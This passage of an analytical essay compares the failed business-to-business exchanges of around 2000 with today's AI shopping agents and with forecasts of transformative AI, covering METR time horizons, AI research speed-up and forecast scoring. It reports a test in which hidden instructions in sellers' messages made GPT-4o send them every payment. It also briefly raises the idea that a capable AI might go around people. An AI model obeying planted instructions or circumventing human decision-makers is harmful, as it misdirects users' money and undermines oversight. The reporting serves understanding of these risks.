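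The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them a good list of businesses, but did worse with more realistic searches. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If purchasing agents behaved like this, a valve maker would gain more from answering faster than from improving its valves. Some models were also easy to manipulate. A business could hide instructions in its messages and get GPT-4o to send it every payment, though this did not work on Claude Sonnet 4.

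Anthropic tested a seller's agent with real money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month that spring. It found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and staff talked it into discounts. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Newer models did considerably better in a second trial later that year. The staff were not typical customers, because they enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, but a shop on the open internet would attract people with stronger motives to trick it.

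Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was closer to MIT's Kasbah. Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Unlike Kasbah's agents, they could describe goods and haggle in ordinary language. In parallel versions of the market, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with Opus got better deals, and those with Haiku did not seem to notice. The trial suggests that software no longer limits this kind of trade as it did in the 1990s. However, the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, so they were probably sympathetic to the project and unlikely to cheat each other.

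These models are a year or more old. Newer ones are much more capable, so they should make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. It is less clear that they will stop favouring the first offer, because nobody deliberately trained the older models to favour it.

### Why agents could succeed where exchanges failed

Most exchanges failed because they started with no trade. AI agents avoid this problem because they can buy from any shop that does not block them, even if the shop has not signed up. They also start with many users. 凤凰网 reported that Meta's Muse passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them shopped with it.

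Agents may also reduce the cost of common standards for trade between firms. An agent that received an ambiguous order could ask the buyer what it meant, as a clerk would. If agents did this reliably, two firms would not need to agree on every code in advance. Visa's results give reason to doubt that they would, and the Black Friday figures do not test it because they concern shoppers.

None of this removes the other obstacles. A pump maker still has to know whether an unfamiliar supplier's valves will fail, and an agent can find the supplier in seconds but cannot test the valves. An agent's access to a shop also depends on the shop's consent or on the courts. One Muse user tried to buy windscreen wipers through the agent from the car-parts chain AutoZone. After 17 hours the agent had failed, and it suggested that he order them himself on Amazon.

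Some shoppers may not want an agent's help. A marketing director quoted by Landymore said shopping was "not really a problem to be solved". That argument is more convincing for clothes than for kitchen rolls. Oteh expects agents to take over travel first, then household goods that people don't care much about.

### Forecasts to check in 2027 and 2028

Oteh's forecast is the easiest to check, because Adyen and Accertify can repeat their counts. For agents to make 10 per cent of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, Adyen's figure would have to rise at least twentyfold in a year, doubling about every twelve weeks. Agent orders on Forter's network grew faster than that between September and November 2026, but they started from almost nothing, and Muse's launch and the Christmas season helped.

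Amazon's policy makes it harder for agents to reach 10 per cent of online purchases by Cyber Monday 2027. If Amazon had 40 per cent of online purchases and let no agents buy, agents would need to make about 17 per cent of online purchases everywhere else. Amazon could change this quickly by letting its own assistant order for customers, since those orders would also count as agent purchases. Online shopping took almost twenty years to rise from 0.9 to 11 per cent of American retail sales. Agents have an easier task because their customers already shop online, but they still look unlikely to reach 10 per cent in time.

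The forecast of $100 billion in sales during 2027 will be harder to judge. If it refers to the United States, it is about 7 or 8 per cent of online retail sales at their early 2026 level. The forecast could prove correct if "drive" includes recommendations, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more if the word covers only purchases made by agents. Gartner's forecast for business buying is for 2028. Checking it will require a definition of what it means for an agent to "intermediate" an order that a factory's planning software already sends automatically.

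## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A forecast of when it will arrive, called a timeline, may give a date for when AI gains certain capabilities, when people widely use them, or when they affect the economy. These dates may be years apart. For example, AI might become able to read a pump maker's drawings and pick the right valve years before the company's purchasing staff use it, if they ever do. Pumps might then take years more to become cheaper, or might not become cheaper at all.

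Analysts forecast how many dollars of trade firms would bring to the exchanges, and theorists forecast how that trade would affect prices, middlemen and the size of firms. By 2000 FreeMarkets was already running online auctions, and listing valves on a website required no technical breakthrough. Most exchanges closed because too few firms used them, so their failure is weak evidence about whether today's forecasts of AI capability are too early. The researchers' hope that software agents would negotiate partnerships between firms comes closest to a failed capability forecast in this history, but even there the lack of willing traders mattered as much as the software.

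### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

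AI improved even faster at mathematics. On Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of very hard problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent when the level opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

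Recent forecasts of these capabilities have erred in both directions, but not by much. In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that the time horizon could reach 8 hours by August 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had not. By March 2026 METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, so the arguments were wrong by roughly half a year.

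Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described an error that went the other way. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours. Two months later, the 12-hour result convinced her that her forecast was much too cautious. But November's figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect, but she may have abandoned a good forecast too soon.

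These forecasts were made a year or less in advance by people who followed the measure closely, so their small errors don't show that anyone can forecast capabilities in 2035.

The measure is also uncertain. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

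A larger doubt is whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use by their own staff. By his estimate, the best model in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he instead used the models that the figures covered, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses, but probably not all of it does.

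Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated since 2024, but cautioned that this might not be true of tasks that are hard to verify.

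Even people who agree on the data can score a capability forecast differently. In 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz looked at the pace of research in one company and Naam looked at everyday reliability in two others.

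### How widely people use it

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day.

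The gap between 53 and 16 per cent resembles the gap in 2000 between firms that planned to buy online and firms that bought much online. An employee who has a chatbot edit an email twice a year counts as a user. But frequent use is rising quickly. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. People have barely begun to let agents complete purchases, and the share of purchases made this way was below half a per cent on Black Friday weekend.

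### What it has done to the economy

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

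Both figures are consistent with a useful technology, though neither looks like an industrial revolution. If the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily each got 10 per cent more done, output per hour would rise by about 1.6 per cent. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal variation. The strongest models had been available for a few months at most when the agency and McKinsey collected their data.

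The longest time horizon grew about 27-fold in under two years, with little effect on measured productivity. A forecaster who looked only at the capability charts would expect transformative AI soon, while one who looked only at productivity might not expect it at all.

### The argument for slow effects

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why the gap might last. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. A better model has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, and then people have to learn the product and reorganise their work around it.

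Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, kept this view after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up trials.

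In the history of B2B trade, ordinary electronic ordering supports this argument better than the failed exchanges do, because it saved large firms money early on and still took decades to carry most of American manufacturers' orders.

Online shopping arrived late, but American B2B marketplaces were apparently still tiny in 2022, which suggests that slow adjustment was not the main problem for the open exchanges. Many established suppliers had stayed away because they would have lost by joining. Kapoor and colleagues' argument only partly covers this sort of resistance. It matters for AI because retailers that block shopping agents will not change their minds merely with time.

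Other markets changed quickly once they were forced to. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, automated soon after a regulator stopped protecting its trading floor. So even within trade, organisations adapt at different speeds.

### Research inside one firm

The main reply to the slow-effects argument is that an AI company can automate its own research without needing a supplier to join an exchange or a hospital to change its procedures. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could improve so fast that forecasts based on ordinary businesses would be useless.

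There is now some evidence that this has started. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

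Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model improves through larger training runs and through better methods. If the training runs are growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times, for overall progress to double. She then used a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

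*speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

With the same computing power, research needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour to go two to three times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because the easiest improvements get used up. Her "naive extrapolation", in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

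This calculation starts from an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. Lorica noted that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Cotra's formula also limits the acceleration. If computing power stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress only ten times faster, and research labour alone cannot produce more chips.

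Kapoor and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is consistent with METR's findings, because AI could greatly speed up coding and experiments while people still choose what to study. But it suggests that human judgement could become the next bottleneck.

The exchange record supports this reply only slightly. Private networks outlasted open exchanges partly because one firm could set up its own network without its competitors' agreement. Changes that need fewer people's consent are easier to make, and research inside one company needs very little. But the record provides no evidence on whether research can speed itself up, because nobody expected B2B exchanges to improve their own design.

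Cotra is also mostly forecasting what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues are mostly forecasting its effects. An AI company might have a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 while the pump maker still ordered the same valves from the same supplier over EDI. The two sides disagree about whether a capable enough AI would still have to wait for people, or might persuade them, go around them, or run its own factories. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles "technological determinism". The history of the exchanges cannot settle this disagreement, because their software was never better than the human buyers at buying valves.

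### What one failure is worth

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new forecast is to come true. The method works only if she chooses the cases before she looks at how they turned out. She then calculates the fraction of forecasts that came true and adjusts it for whatever is different this time.

The exchange boom is one case, and people remember it because it failed. Suppose there have been 50 prominent technology forecasts, and that either 20 or 80 per cent of such forecasts fail, with both rates equally likely at the outset. If someone picks one forecast at random and it turns out to have failed, the odds become four to one in favour of the higher rate. But someone who searches all 50 for a failure will almost certainly find one at either rate, since even at the lower rate the chance that all 50 succeeded is about 1 in 70,000.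 Finding a failure this way is therefore almost no evidence about which rate is right.

AI's successes are also reported selectively. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 unsolved problems in advance and gave five models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent), and the other models solved none. A reader who had seen only the announcements would have expected a much higher rate. Still, solving two open problems without human help is remarkable, and a larger budget or a newer model would presumably do better.

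Larger studies of technology forecasts are more useful than one famous failure. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers did better than most. In their data, forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, which weakens the case for pushing every date back by a few years.

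A forecaster's hit rate depends heavily on who does the scoring. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. He later reviewed 147 of them and judged 127, or 86 per cent, correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions, their verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong also divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and the volunteers judged more than half of them clearly false.

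Some of this disagreement probably arises because some judges score whether a capability exists and others score how widely it is used. If a forecaster predicts that people will commonly use telephones that translate, one judge may count the forecast as correct because such a telephone exists, while another checks how many people own one. The exchange forecasts would also have scored well if they had only required that a working exchange exist.

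None of these studies gives a base rate for transformative AI. They mostly check whether a predicted technology appeared, and computing forecasts did well by that test, which is some reason to take forecasts of AI capabilities seriously. There are too few past cases of economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution to calculate a base rate for them.

### A timeline in steps

A forecaster can separate capability, use and effect by giving each its own probability. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the middle column shows the probability of each step if the earlier steps have happened, and the last column shows its overall probability.

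| Step | If the earlier steps happen | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work as well as skilled staff by 2030 | 60% | 60% |
| Firms hand over much of that work by 2033 | 50% | 32% |
| The economy grows several times faster than usual by 2035 | 40% | 13.4% |
| All three multiplied | 12% | 2.6% |

The 32 per cent includes a 5 per cent chance that firms hand over the work by 2033 even though AI was not ready by 2030. The 13.4 per cent is the overall estimate of how likely very fast growth is by 2035, and it includes a 2 per cent chance of such growth when an earlier step has failed or come late.

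Anyone who assumes that transformation follows as soon as AI is capable would answer 60 per cent, which is more than four times too high. Leaving out only the step in which firms adopt AI gives 60 per cent × 40 per cent, or 24 per cent. Many forecasters in 2000 made this mistake when they inferred how much trade an exchange would carry from what it could do for a buyer, and paid little attention to whether suppliers would join.

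The opposite mistake is to multiply the figures in the last column as if the steps were independent. Firms are far more likely to hand work to AI that can do it, and growth is far more likely once they have. Ignoring this gives 2.6 per cent, about a fifth of the right answer. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely this way by adding steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent, even if success at the first few would make the rest nearly certain.

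The middle column is harder to get right than it sounds. To estimate the 50 per cent, a forecaster has to imagine 2033 in a world where AI has matched skilled office staff for three years, rather than today's firms with slightly better software. If AI research speeds up as Cotra thinks it could, AI in that world would also be far stronger than the first step requires, and both later probabilities should be higher.

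### What to change in a forecast

The record of electronic exchanges is a reason to reconsider the probability of adoption, particularly for work that involves more than one firm. If a forecaster had assumed that suppliers, customers and competitors would all cooperate, and now lowered that probability from 50 to 40 per cent, her estimated chance of very fast growth by 2035 would fall from 13.4 to about 11 per cent. Her 60 per cent estimate for capability would not change. For work inside a single firm, such as writing software or running experiments, she has little reason to change any of her estimates.

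The record also gives reason to ask what a forecast counts, since the trillions of dollars forecast in 2000 depended heavily on whether they included electronic data interchange (EDI). "AI will do most research by 2030" could mean that AI will be able to do it, that laboratories will let it, or that discoveries will come faster as a result. Each of these needs its own date and measure. People who sell AI, or advice about it, have some of the same reasons to prefer large numbers that research firms had in 2000, so their forecasts deserve the same questions about method.

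Forrester's forecast of marketplace trade was so much further off than its forecast of total electronic trade that the old forecasts offer no obvious correction factor for new ones. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is also not good evidence that AI capabilities will stall. A forecaster who expects AI to match skilled staff by 2030 should change her mind about that if time horizons stop growing, or if models keep failing at work that nobody can check automatically, but not because Chemdex closed.
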